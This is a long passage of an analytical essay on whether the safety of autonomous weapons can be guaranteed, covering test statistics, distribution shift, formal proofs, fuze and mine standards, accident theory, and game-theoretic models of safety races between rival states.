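3. **Conditional guarantee:** the harm cannot happen as long as stated conditions hold. For example, a weapon cannot fire outside a marked area as long as its navigation is accurate to within 50 metres.

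No engineer can honestly guarantee that a working weapon is absolutely safe, because parts break, people make mistakes in assembly, and some causes of failure are ones nobody foresees. In *Proving Fuze Safety*, a briefing from the US Army's fuze division, Redington (2024) jokes that a designer can claim a system is 100% safe, "but not 100% of the time".

Safety can be guaranteed in two limited senses. A rate guarantee allows some accidents, up to a stated rate, and holds only in conditions like those in which the rate was measured. A conditional guarantee rules out accidents as long as its conditions hold, but an enemy may be able to break those conditions.

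### What tests without a failure prove

Suppose a weapon has the same probability p of making a wrong strike in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials pass without a wrong strike is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the limit that n clean trials establish with 95% confidence, engineers look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the true rate were higher than this, a clean run would be less than 5% likely. The number of trials needed rises quickly as the limit gets stricter:

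| Rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Cost if each trial uses up a $500 drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $150,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $1.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $15 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $1.5 billion |

Showing that a drone makes a wrong strike in no more than one in 10,000 sorties would use up all 30,000 drones in the Pentagon's 2026 order, at the American price of $5,000 each. If a type of drone in the second American drone competition made no wrong strikes in its about 81 sorties, its true rate of wrong strikes could still have been nearly 4%.

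Engineers can run some trials without destroying a drone, by flying the sensor and targeting program over test objects without a warhead, recording what the weapon would have attacked, and landing it again. They can also use simulation. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that engineers may be able to test a complete system sufficiently if they can automate the tests or simulate its surroundings realistically. But a simulation reveals only failures caused by things its programmers included.

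One wrong strike in the trials raises the limit from about 3 ÷ n to 4.7 ÷ n, so engineers need about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000 to establish a limit of one in 10,000. If they fix the fault instead, they have a new version of the software, and *Safety Case Templates* points out that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested. On a strict view, each update would therefore require another 30,000 trials. The Pentagon's directive requires a review after substantial changes, but Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) complain in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that it doesn't define "substantial".

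Earlier evidence can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose that, from analysing the design, engineers think there is a 90% chance that the failure rate is one in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is one in 1,000. A weapon with the higher rate would get through 3,000 trials without a failure only 5% of the time, while one with the lower rate would do so 97% of the time. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the engineers can be more than 99% confident in the lower rate. The table requires ten times as many trials for a rate of one in 10,000. The engineers need fewer only because they assumed from the start that no rate between their two was possible.

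Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied this kind of reasoning without assuming that trials are independent. They found that unless assessors start with a certain level of confidence, a long series of successes will eventually make them less confident that the system is reliable enough. In some cases, a record with no failures justifies less confidence than a record with a few. This is probably because a perfect record can mean the trials were too much alike.

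For example, suppose engineers run 1,000 trials at each of 30 sites, or 30,000 in total. If the weapon's failures depend entirely on the site's soil, buildings or vegetation, the engineers have in effect run only 30 trials. By the same formula, the weapon could still fail at up to 10% of the places an army might send it.

### Why the measured rate may not hold in war

A test result applies to war only if the weapon meets the same mixture of conditions there. Engineers call a change in that mixture distribution shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes several forms, which have different effects on a targeting program:

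- In a covariate shift, the images change, for instance in brightness or contrast, but a given object still belongs to the same class.
- In a label shift, some classes become more or less common. If lawful targets become rarer, for example, a larger share of strikes will be wrong.
- In a concept shift, the same image comes to mean something different. For example, an army might start carrying ammunition in white vans that look just like those of local bakers.

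Even rare conditions can greatly raise a weapon's overall error rate. Suppose a weapon makes one wrong strike per 10,000 missions in the conditions its engineers tested, but 500 per 10,000 in dust storms, which they didn't test. If 2% of missions take place in dust storms, the overall rate is about 11 per 10,000. This is about 11 times the rate the engineers measured, even though their measurement was accurate for the conditions they tested.

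Simmons-Edler and colleagues think learned targeting programs are especially prone to this problem. Such a program learns its rules from examples instead of following rules people wrote, and its performance can drop sharply after changes that a person would consider irrelevant. Even if it is trained on varied landscapes, engineers who validate it only in temperate Europe will adjust it until it does well there, which may make it worse in the tropics, where nobody will have tested it. The article is a position paper, not an experiment, and its example of a program trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert is hypothetical. But the mechanism is well known in civilian AI.

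One response is to add a second program that checks for unfamiliar conditions and stops the weapon from firing when it finds them. In the dust-storm example, a monitor that detects 90% of the dangerous missions would cut wrong strikes from 11 to about two per 10,000 missions. If it also raises a false alarm in 5% of ordinary missions, the weapon would abandon about 670 of every 10,000 missions to avoid nine wrong strikes.

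The monitor also has to react before the weapon fires. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) considers both whether and how quickly detectors detect a shift in aerial images, such as those from search-and-rescue drones. It reports that even models built specially for such images perform inconsistently when conditions change. A monitor that compares images would probably miss the white vans, because they look exactly as they did before.

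An enemy will look for the conditions in which a weapon fails and stage them, as with the bus that a program mistakes for a missile launcher. Hall (2017), an analyst on the US Joint Staff, conceded in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* that operators found it increasingly difficult to predict how a system would perform against an adversary who adapts. *White paper* (2026), on transferring civilian research to defence, goes further, arguing that tests in normal conditions provide "no evidence" of how a model behaves when an adversary is present. That is slightly too strong, since a weapon that fails without an enemy will probably fail with one too. But good results in normal conditions put no upper limit on how often a weapon will fail when an enemy is trying to make it fail.

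Engineers can search for those failures first. *White paper* describes OpenSBT, a tool that searches in simulation for situations in which a self-driving system fails. Its developers and the car-parts maker DENSO tried it on automatic emergency braking. *White paper* suggests that the same method could search for the jamming or false signals that make a drone lose its way or misidentify a target. This should reveal faults that random trials would miss, but it cannot provide a failure rate, because it is designed to find bad cases. If the search finds nothing, failures may still exist, and an enemy with a captured drone may search for longer.

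### What a formal proof can cover

A formal proof establishes mathematically that a program obeys a stated rule for every possible input. Testing cannot do this. A program with 100 yes-or-no inputs has about 10³⁰ combinations of them, far more than anyone could try. To prove that a weapon will not arm outside an area or after a deadline, engineers can show that every route through the program to the "arm" command passes through a check like this:

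arm only if (position is inside the area) and (time is before the deadline)

The proof applies to the position that the program receives, which may differ from the weapon's actual position. If the navigation error never exceeds 50 metres, the designer can prevent the weapon from arming outside the boundary by requiring the received position to be at least 50 metres inside it. But an enemy who sends false satellite signals might create an error of five kilometres. The proof would still be correct, but its assumption about the navigation error would be false. The designer can reduce this danger by adding a second means of navigation and keeping the weapon unarmed when the two disagree. A deadline is easier to protect, because the weapon can carry its own clock.

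Designers also have to choose the right rule. A weapon that stays inside an area may still fire at something outside it, so they may need a separate rule about where the shot lands. A proof can provide only what Hall calls verification, which checks that a system meets its requirements, and not validation, which checks that it operates as intended.

Proof is most practical for small programs. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, CNAS, 2016) cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, though rigorous testing has sometimes reduced the rate to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at those low rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Some can be serious. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, a software error that testing had missed shut down their computers as they crossed the international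 date line. A designer can avoid having to prove millions of lines correct by putting the area and time checks in a short, separate program that controls whether the warhead can arm.

Engineers cannot prove that a program recognises combatants correctly, because they would need a precise rule linking the program's inputs to the correct answer. Whether someone is a lawful target can depend on what they are doing, which group they belong to and whether they are trying to surrender, and two people who look identical on camera may differ in all three. Engineers can sometimes prove that small changes to an image will not change a program's answer. This helps against deceptive images, but it does not show that the answer is correct, since a program could meet this standard while consistently misidentifying a shepherd as a soldier.

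### Fuzes and the one-in-a-million rule

Older weapons have long had numerical safety rules. A fuze makes a warhead explode at the right moment and keeps it from exploding earlier. The American standard for fuzes, MIL-STD-1316, sets limits for each stage between the factory and the point at which the munition is far enough away not to endanger the people who launched it:

| Stage | Limit for arming too early | Limit for exploding too early |
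|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Before leaving the launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Before reaching a safe distance | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

Nobody fires three million munitions to check such a limit. Under *MIL-STD-1316E*, an earlier revision of the standard, designers had to calculate the rate and then verify it by test and analysis "to the extent practical". Designers can, however, test whether a fuze works when it should. Fowler (1999), in *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles*, a US Navy guide, gives a typical upper requirement of 99.5% reliability with 90% confidence, which can be demonstrated by about 460 trials without a failure. Fowler also notes that making a fuze safer does not normally make it more reliable, since each extra lock is another part that may fail to open.

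To calculate a rate as low as one in a million, designers use a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that could combine to cause an accident. If an accident requires two independent failures with probabilities A and B, its probability is A × B. If either failure is enough, the accident's probability is A + B − A × B. Two locks that fail independently, each once in 1,000 uses, fail together once in a million. Engineers can check each lock with about 3,000 trials instead of testing the pair three million times.

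This saving depends on the locks being independent. If overheating disables both in one use out of 100,000, both locks fail in about 11 uses per million, or 11 times the limit. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012), a briefing on the planned next revision, describes a requirement for at least two independent safety features that share as few causes of failure as possible. A fuze also had to remain unable to arm until it sensed conditions that occur only during or after launch. In an artillery shell, for example, one lock might respond to the shock of firing and another to the shell's spin.

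Designers can apply the same method to software they don't trust. Redington explains that they may assume a program will fail every time and show that independent locks still keep the warhead safe. A designer of autonomous weapons could likewise assume that the targeting program is always wrong and ask what else would prevent a bad strike. A separate lock on position would prevent strikes outside the permitted area. Inside it, there may be nothing to stop the weapon from attacking a bus unless a person or an independent sensor checks the target. Fowler notes that the fuze standard does not normally cover target detection, so a weapon can fully meet the standard and still destroy the wrong vehicle.

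A fault tree also includes only the failures that someone thought of. Redington recalls certified components that failed because someone had marked them with the word "pass". In another case, a technician did not follow an instruction to cut some strings with scissors, which set off a chain of faults that ended a 1997 space shuttle flight early.

### Mines that stop working

A landmine also attacks without further human action, and it may remain dangerous long after a war. The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (amended 1996) limits how long anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft may stay active. At least 90% must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that disables it, for example by running down its battery, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

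If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days, and up to ten may still work after 120. If the self-destruct mechanism destroys only the required 90%, the backup has to disable 99% of the rest. To show by testing alone that the mines meet the one-in-1,000 limit, engineers would have to activate about 3,000 of them and find none still working after 120 days.

The same limits apply to anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand, unless the mines are in a marked, fenced and monitored area. For other scattered mines, such as those against vehicles, the protocol requires self-destruction or similar features only "to the extent feasible". It also let states delay compliance for older mines by up to nine years. The protocol came into force in December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps*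 page in the United Nations' treaty collection.

The limits restrict how long the mines remain dangerous, but not whom they kill. A mine that meets the limits may still explode under a soldier or a child during its first 30 days. Similarly, a drone that destroys itself after two hours cannot hit anyone the next day, but the timer doesn't affect which targets it chooses during those two hours.

### How much damage a failure can do

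Scharre argues that a weapon's risk depends on both how often it fails and what he calls its damage potential, the amount of harm it could do before a person can stop or correct it. Damage potential depends on how powerful the weapon is, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long people take to notice and respond.

Scharre compares two existing weapons that home in on radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and its operator launches it at a known or likely radar. The Israeli Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same sensor, which sometimes mistook civilian transmitters for military radars, the Harpy would have over 30 times as long to make that mistake, and would search a much larger area. But each weapon can make only one wrong strike, because it destroys itself. Scharre also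 imagines a reusable autonomous drone with several missiles, which could repeat the mistake until it had fired them all.

A low failure rate can therefore be misleading. Suppose a weapon with a human in the loop makes a mistake in one of every 1,000 missions, and its operator stops it after one wrong strike. Suppose an autonomous weapon makes a mistake in one of every 10,000 missions, but makes 20 wrong strikes each time. Over 10,000 missions, the weapon with a human in the loop would make ten wrong strikes and the autonomous one would make 20.

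Identical weapons can also fail together because they share a flaw, whereas people in the same situation, as Scharre points out, make different mistakes. If 500 drones each independently have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on a given day, there will be one failure every two days on average, and almost never more than a few at once. If the cause is a shared flaw that appears on one day in 1,000, the average is the same, but all 500 drones fail on that day. A commander can replace one failed drone, but could lose a battle if all 500 attacked friendly troops at once.

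Safety also depends on how many opportunities a weapon has to make an error. Scharre notes that Patriot units in 2003 could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even an error rate of one in 10,000 per observation could have meant hundreds shot down. Anyone guaranteeing an error rate therefore has to specify whether it applies to each mission, each hour or each object the weapon examines.

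Conditional guarantees are especially useful here, because a designer can limit the damage without knowing how often the targeting program fails. If a separate, proven program blocks the autonomous weapon in the example after two shots until a person resets it, the weapon makes at most two wrong strikes per failure instead of 20. Over 10,000 missions, it does a fifth as much harm as the supervised weapon. An enemy can exploit such a limit. The limit also applies to each weapon separately, so 500 drones with a shared flaw could still make 1,000 wrong strikes. A commander can guard against a shared flaw by limiting how many drones operate at once.

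### Whether accidents are inevitable

Scharre draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure quickly leads to the next.

The standard example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have warned the operators. A relief valve then opened as designed but stuck open, and its indicator also failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the stuck one.

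Part of the theory is arithmetic. If a weapon fails once in 10,000 missions on average, the chance of at least one failure is 63% over 10,000 missions and 95% over 30,000. But accidents are "inevitable" in this sense whether they happen once a month or once a century. The theory's more important claim is that nobody can reliably predict the rate, because accidents come from combinations that nobody considered. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, NASA's working engineers estimated the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight at about one in 100, while managers estimated it at one in 100,000. NASA lost Columbia fewer than 100 missions later, which suggests that the engineers were closer.

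A shared cause can also disable any number of backups at once. In 2011 a tsunami more than 40 feet high overtopped the 30-foot walls at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant and knocked out 12 of its 13 backup generators. If the generators had failed independently, each with a one-in-100 chance, the chance of losing 12 would have been less than one in a billion trillion.

A designer can respond by loosening the coupling, for example by requiring a person to approve each attack. In the American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells, an operator confirms every target, and software marks out a no-fire sector around each friendly aircraft. The two checks have different weaknesses, so they are less likely to fail together than two copies of the same program.

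High-reliability organisations run dangerous systems for decades with very few accidents. Researchers attribute this to well-trained people who expect failures and study near misses. Scharre's military example is the US Navy's submarine force. Between 1915 and 1963, the navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. After the USS Thresher sank in 1963, the navy introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on design, materials, manufacture and testing. By 2003 it had lost only one more submarine, the USS Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified.

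No certified submarine has been lost in forty years. By the same formula as for weapons tests, this gives 95% confidence that the loss rate is below 3 ÷ 40 a year, or one loss every 13 years, but it does not prove that the risk is zero. If the two periods are otherwise comparable, the rate is at least four times lower than before. A certified submarine may yet sink, so SUBSAFE does not refute Perrow, but its record shows that "inevitable" accidents can become rare enough to change whether a system is worth operating.

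Scharre doubts that armed forces could repeat this success with autonomous weapons. Enemies do not usually cause submarine losses outside combat, and Russia's submarines have had far more accidents than America's. Even nuclear weapons, which get exceptional attention, have not always been handled carefully. In 2007 a US Air Force bomber carried six of them between two bases without its crew knowing, and nobody noticed until the next day. Still, no nuclear weapon has exploded by accident.

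SUBSAFE's methods seem best suited to large, expensive autonomous weapons, such as uncrewed submarines, that a small group of specialists can maintain for years. They would be much harder to apply to 200,000 cheap drones whose designs change every six months and whose operators may have had two hours of training.

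## Whether safety depends on winning

Thorough testing, extra locks and strict maintenance take time and money that a state could spend on fighting power. Some officials and writers conclude that a state must make sure of winning before it can afford much safety. The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Safety makes weapons slower to field, more expensive or less effective.
2. Rivals will not accept that loss, so a state that accepts it alone falls behind.
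3. A state that loses a war cannot protect its people or enforce its standards.
4. A state should therefore pursue safety only once it is sure of success.

Few people defend all four steps, and some who accept the premises stop short of the conclusion.

### Defenders of the argument

In the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*, the defence researcher T. X. Hammes argues that a government wrongs its citizens if it sends them to war without the weapons to win. He expects that fighting a major war without autonomous weapons would cause many military and civilian deaths and might lose the war. He thinks the jamming and mass use of drones in Ukraine will lead to full autonomy. He criticises the Pentagon's directive for its slow approval process and for not mentioning a duty to protect troops or improve their chances of success.

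Hammes makes an exception for hunting individuals, which the United States did with drones for about two decades. Its analysts, senior officers and lawyers had days or weeks to consider each strike. He thinks the country was right to refuse autonomous weapons for this purpose, and still would be. He therefore bases the amount of care on the kind of war and the time available, rather than on whether the country has already made sure of winning.

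The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, applies similar reasoning to AI in general. In its AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) told senior staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI system does what its designers and users intend. The strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as operational risks.

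Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the Pentagon's strategy measures success by how fast the department adopts AI, not by whether the AI is reliable. This is slightly unfair, because the strategy also calls for measures of AI's effect on missions. A bigger weakness is that the strategy doesn't estimate the risks of moving slowly or of moving quickly. Moving slowly may well be the greater risk for software that drafts reports, but the reverse could easily be true for software that selects targets.

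### Safety that improves performance

Whether a safety measure reduces performance depends on the measure. Requiring human approval can make a ship's gun too slow, but avoiding wrong strikes also saves munitions and friendly aircraft. American contracts now require qualities that make AI safer, most of which a commander who cared only about winning would also want. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the administration's new approach requires AI to be reliable, robust in unexpected conditions, steerable to the commander's intent and controllable.

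*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that lower safety standards may weaken the state that adopts them, because unreliable AI leads to mistakes in battle and an enemy can exploit its security flaws. The argument relies on principles of safety engineering and known weaknesses of AI models, and the paper does not measure losses in any war.

There is some historical evidence that a side harms itself by hurrying. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), notes that aviation accidents killed more than 15,000 people on American soil while the US military was rapidly modernising its aircraft during the Second World War. But this does not prove that slower modernisation would have been better, since the country needed the aircraft to fight.

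President Eisenhower made a real sacrifice of safety when he authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion if a breakdown in communications kept them from reaching him. He knew this made it more likely that someone lower down would start a nuclear war by mistake.

The premise is therefore true of only some safety measures. Even if the rest of the argument is right, it gives a state no reason to postpone measures that cost nothing or help it win.

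### Why both sides may hurry

The claim that rivals will not accept a loss of performance is easiest to examine with an illustration, in which all the numbers are invented. Two states are developing the same type of autonomous weapon, and each can be careful or fast. Winning is worth 100 points, and a disaster, such as an unintended war, costs each side 200 points whoever causes it. A state's average result is:

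100 × its chance of winning − 200 × the chance of disaster

If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and the chance of disaster is 2%, so each gets 50 − 4 = 46. If only one is fast, it wins 80% of the time and the chance of disaster rises to 10%, so the fast side gets 80 − 20 = 60 and the careful side gets 20 − 20 = 0. If both are fast, the odds are even again but the chance of disaster is 18%, so each gets 50 − 36 = 14.

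| A state's own choice | Result if its rival is careful | Result if its rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 46 | 0 |
| Fast | 60 | 14 |

A state does better by being fast, whatever its rival does. Both states therefore hurry and get 14 each, although they could have had 46 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* quotes the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, using the term to describe governments that want responsible limits on military AI but fear falling behind their adversaries.

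If both sides hurry, each still wins half the time, just as it would if both were careful. If each side waited until it was sure of winning before taking care, neither would ever take care.

The dilemma also depends on how often a fast side beats a careful one. Suppose it wins only 55% of the time. The fast side then gets 35 and the careful side gets 25. Care is now better whatever the rival does, because it yields 46 instead of 35 against a careful rival and 25 instead of 14 against a fast one. With the other numbers unchanged, care is the better choice whenever the fast side's chance of beating a careful rival is below 66%.

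Being careful is also the better choice if a disaster is bad enough. Suppose a disaster means a loss of 1,000 points and the fast side wins 80% of the time. A state facing a careful rival then gets 30 by being careful and −20 by being fast. Facing a fast rival, it gets −80 by being careful and −130 by being fast. Being careful is better in both cases as long as the loss from a disaster is more than 375 points. Rivals may therefore accept slower or weaker weapons out of self-interest, if haste helps them little or they fear an accident enough.

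### How decisiveness and enmity affect safety

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, built a race model in which states choose how much safety to give up, instead of simply being careful or fast. Two states compete to build a powerful military technology. Each has a research capability x that it cannot change during the race, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety reduces performance by the same amount:

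performance k = x − s

chance that state 1 wins = e^(m × k₁) ÷ (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

The number m is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead in performance improves a state's odds of winning. The winner uses the technology, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. A state values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and its rival's safe victory at 1 − η, where η is enmity and can be as high as 1.

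Suppose two equally capable states both choose a safety level of 0.9, and one then cuts its level to 0.8. If enmity is 1, a state values only its own safe victory, so its average result is its chance of winning times its safety level. Before the cut, that is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Afterwards, it depends on how decisive the race is:

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning after the cut | Average result after the cut |
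|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 62% | 0.50 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.70 |

A competitor gains by cutting safety in the two more decisive races but not in the least decisive one. Emery-Xu and colleagues found more generally that decisive races are usually more dangerous. Their main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody knew how much extra effort would help, and scientists in rival countries still published important results. As the estimates narrowed, the United States greatly increased its spending and took more risks.

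Leaders who believe that a defeated state can protect nobody think a rival's victory is about as bad as a disaster, so their enmity, η, is close to 1. If η is 0.2, the same cut in safety in a race with a decisiveness of 5 lowers the state's average result from 0.81 to 0.77, so the state is better off not making it. The more firmly leaders on both sides believe that defeat would be ruinous, the more safety they give up and the more likely a disaster becomes.

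Emery-Xu and colleagues expect little corner-cutting in a race to build a new fighter jet or tank, because losing is only slightly worse than winning. The stakes for most autonomous weapons seem closer to those of a new jet than to those of the first atomic bomb, although a country facing invasion may disagree. However, races to improve existing technology also tend to be decisive, because engineers know how to turn effort into progress. This decisiveness discourages care with a new drone, even though the low stakes encourage it.

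In the basic model only the winner uses the technology, but both sides in a war are likely to use autonomous weapons. When the loser's safety level also affects the risk, the danger increases, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own care and so takes less care.

### What rivals know about each other

Emery-Xu and colleagues also compared cases where each state knows neither side's capability, only its own, or both. Knowing neither is always at least as safe as knowing only one's own, because a state that cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind has less reason to take risks.

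If the states learn that their capabilities are far apart, they compete less, but if they learn that they are close, both cut safety to get ahead. This is clearest when the state with the better performance always wins. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead in capability divided by the enmity, η, up to a maximum of 1. If the enmity is 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead chooses complete safety, one that is 0.45 ahead accepts a 50% chance of disaster, and one that is 0.09 ahead accepts a 90% chance.

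Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in less decisive races. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge stopped being safer at a decisiveness of about 6.

Secrecy has its own danger, because a state may wrongly think it is behind. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning them out like sausages. The Americans hurried to catch up. When they learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. But openness can also start a race, as it did in 1957 when the Soviet satellite Sputnik revealed how close the two countries were in space technology.

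These cases make the mechanism plausible but do not test it. Emery-Xu and colleagues classified the risk in each as high or low without measuring it, and many other factors also drove the Cold War.

### When to deploy a risky weapon

Stafford and colleagues model a different choice: whether to deploy a technology now or wait until it is better understood. Two states can move up through three levels of knowledge, with a fixed chance of advancing in each period, and each can see the other's level. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or (above the lowest level) deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state at the highest level can deploy without risk, so a state may gain by waiting. The model assumes that a disaster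 is worse than defeat for both states.

Making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely, an effect that *Safety Not Guaranteed* calls risk compensation. In an example with low enmity, one state is ahead and the other is a level behind. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both can hold back. Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can still wait. Below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have. An improvement that cuts the danger from 21% to 16% can therefore lead both to deploy a weapon they would otherwise not have used. Once both are deploying it, further improvements reduce the overall risk.

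Improving an autonomous weapon's targeting could lead to more wrong strikes if it persuades the military to field the weapon. The LOCAAS munition was never fielded, so it made no wrong strikes. A slightly better targeting program might have overcome the Pentagon's doubts, and the improved weapon would then have made some. Whether that would have been worse overall depends on which weapons it would have replaced.

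Stafford and colleagues also found that a state can be most dangerous when it is behind but still has a chance of winning. A state with little hope of winning gives up. A state that is only somewhat behind, hates the prospect of losing and has a fairly effective weapon may deploy it too early. If it catches up, it becomes more careful because it can achieve the same performance more safely. The leader may also deploy early, to end the race before its rival causes a disaster. Trying to make sure of winning first can therefore increase the danger if it leaves a hostile rival behind but still with a chance of winning.

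This seems to contradict the finding of Emery-Xu and colleagues that close races are dangerous when each side knows the other's capability. The findings differ because Stafford and colleagues assume that a state that catches up also learns to deploy more safely, whereas in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model a more capable state performs better but must still give up some performance for safety. Which model fits better depends on whether engineers learn to make a weapon safe while making it effective. This is more likely if the program confuses lorries with launchers than if it cannot recognise surrender, because correcting the first fault also helps the weapon hit its intended targets.

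### Disasters that harm both sides

More recent models disagree about whether fear of a shared disaster makes rivals hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every economically important field. In the model, a state chooses to pause out of self-interest if it thinks losing control of the AI would be harmful enough. At some intermediate levels of harm, each state prefers to pause only if the other does.

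The earlier illustration produces this result with two changes. Suppose a disaster is a loss of 500, and its chance when both states are fast is 12% instead of 18%, because the second fast state adds little to the danger. If its rival is careful, a state gets 40 by being careful and 30 by being fast. If its rival is fast, it gets −30 by being careful and −10 by being fast. Each state then does best by matching the other, so both can be careful if each trusts the other to be careful. For such rivals, inspections and reliable promises may achieve more than a lead in the race.

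David Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached the opposite conclusion for a race that is already under way, in which the loser gets almost nothing. If a disaster would harm both sides equally and is just as likely whatever a state does, the harm doesn't affect that state's decision. Suppose a fast rival makes the chance of disaster 18% whether the state is fast or careful. If the disaster's harm is D, the state gets 50 − 0.18 × D by being fast and 20 − 0.18 × D by being careful, so being fast is 30 points better however large D is.

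Tan suggests that autonomous weapons are a plausible example of such a race, but this is doubtful for most of them. Each side's accidents come largely from its own weapons, so a careful state prevents accidents even if its rival is careless. Many accidents also harm only one side, or civilians nearby, and do not cancel out in this way. Tan's reasoning is more convincing where either side's weapons could start a war between nuclear powers.

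### Holding back alone

*Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* and *On AI Weapons*, an essay by the EA Forum user kbog, both oppose campaigns against autonomous weapons. Kbog worries that these campaigns mostly influence Western democracies, whose military strength helps protect countries such as Georgia and Taiwan. If Western engineers refuse to work on military AI while Russian and Chinese engineers keep working on it, the balance of power shifts towards Russia and China. Kbog adds that those two countries would then have less reason to agree to a ban, because they could expect to outpace the West without one.

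Campaigners usually reply that they want a treaty that binds everyone, and that a state has to be willing to give up a weapon before it can negotiate. Kbog accepts that working directly for a treaty does not have the same drawback. They mainly disagree about whether public hostility to these weapons at home makes a treaty more likely or just weakens one side. Neither offers measurements, and both effects could occur at once.

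Kbog's main example is Google, which quit the Pentagon's Maven project after employees protested. Eleven of them resigned. But the project continued, and Palantir now supplies the Maven system. The example suggests that a single company's refusal does little lasting damage to a country's military strength and does little to restrain the military.

A more recent refusal led to a harsher response. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that in February 2026 the AI company Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use its Claude model to govern autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of US citizens. Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI, and declared the company a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts. The dispute went to federal court. Companies that could lose government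 business this way have a reason not to set their own limits, even if their rivals would have been willing to set the same ones.

None of this shows that a state should field unsafe weapons. Giving up a weapon altogether is a much greater sacrifice than taking three months to test it. Kbog accepts much of the claim about rivals but does not conclude that safety should wait for victory, and recommends working directly for good safety and ethical standards.

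### The duty to test before deployment

*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* (Regan and Davidovic, 2023) derives a duty to test weapons from the reason for having armed forces. A state may prepare for war to protect people from violent attack, so it must prepare in ways that reduce the risk of starting an unjust war or killing people unjustly during a war. Before a state deploys a weapon that uses AI in targeting, it must rigorously test the weapon's safety and reliability and review whether the weapon can comply with international law. This duty applies before a war begins, when nobody can be sure who would win.

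Testing in this sense includes more than a final trial. Engineers define the environments in which the weapon may operate, and repeat some tests when an army moves it to a new one. They compare the weapon with the alternatives, including giving part of the task to a person. They also try to ensure that the weapon causes no harm if it fails.

An army can deploy a weapon gradually while testing continues. Regan and Davidovic compare this to hospitals, which let junior doctors do riskier work unsupervised as they gain experience. A drone might at first attack only radar stations far from any town, and the army could collect evidence there before allowing it to search for vehicles on busy roads. Troops would get a useful weapon early, which partly answers the complaint that testing leaves them without one.

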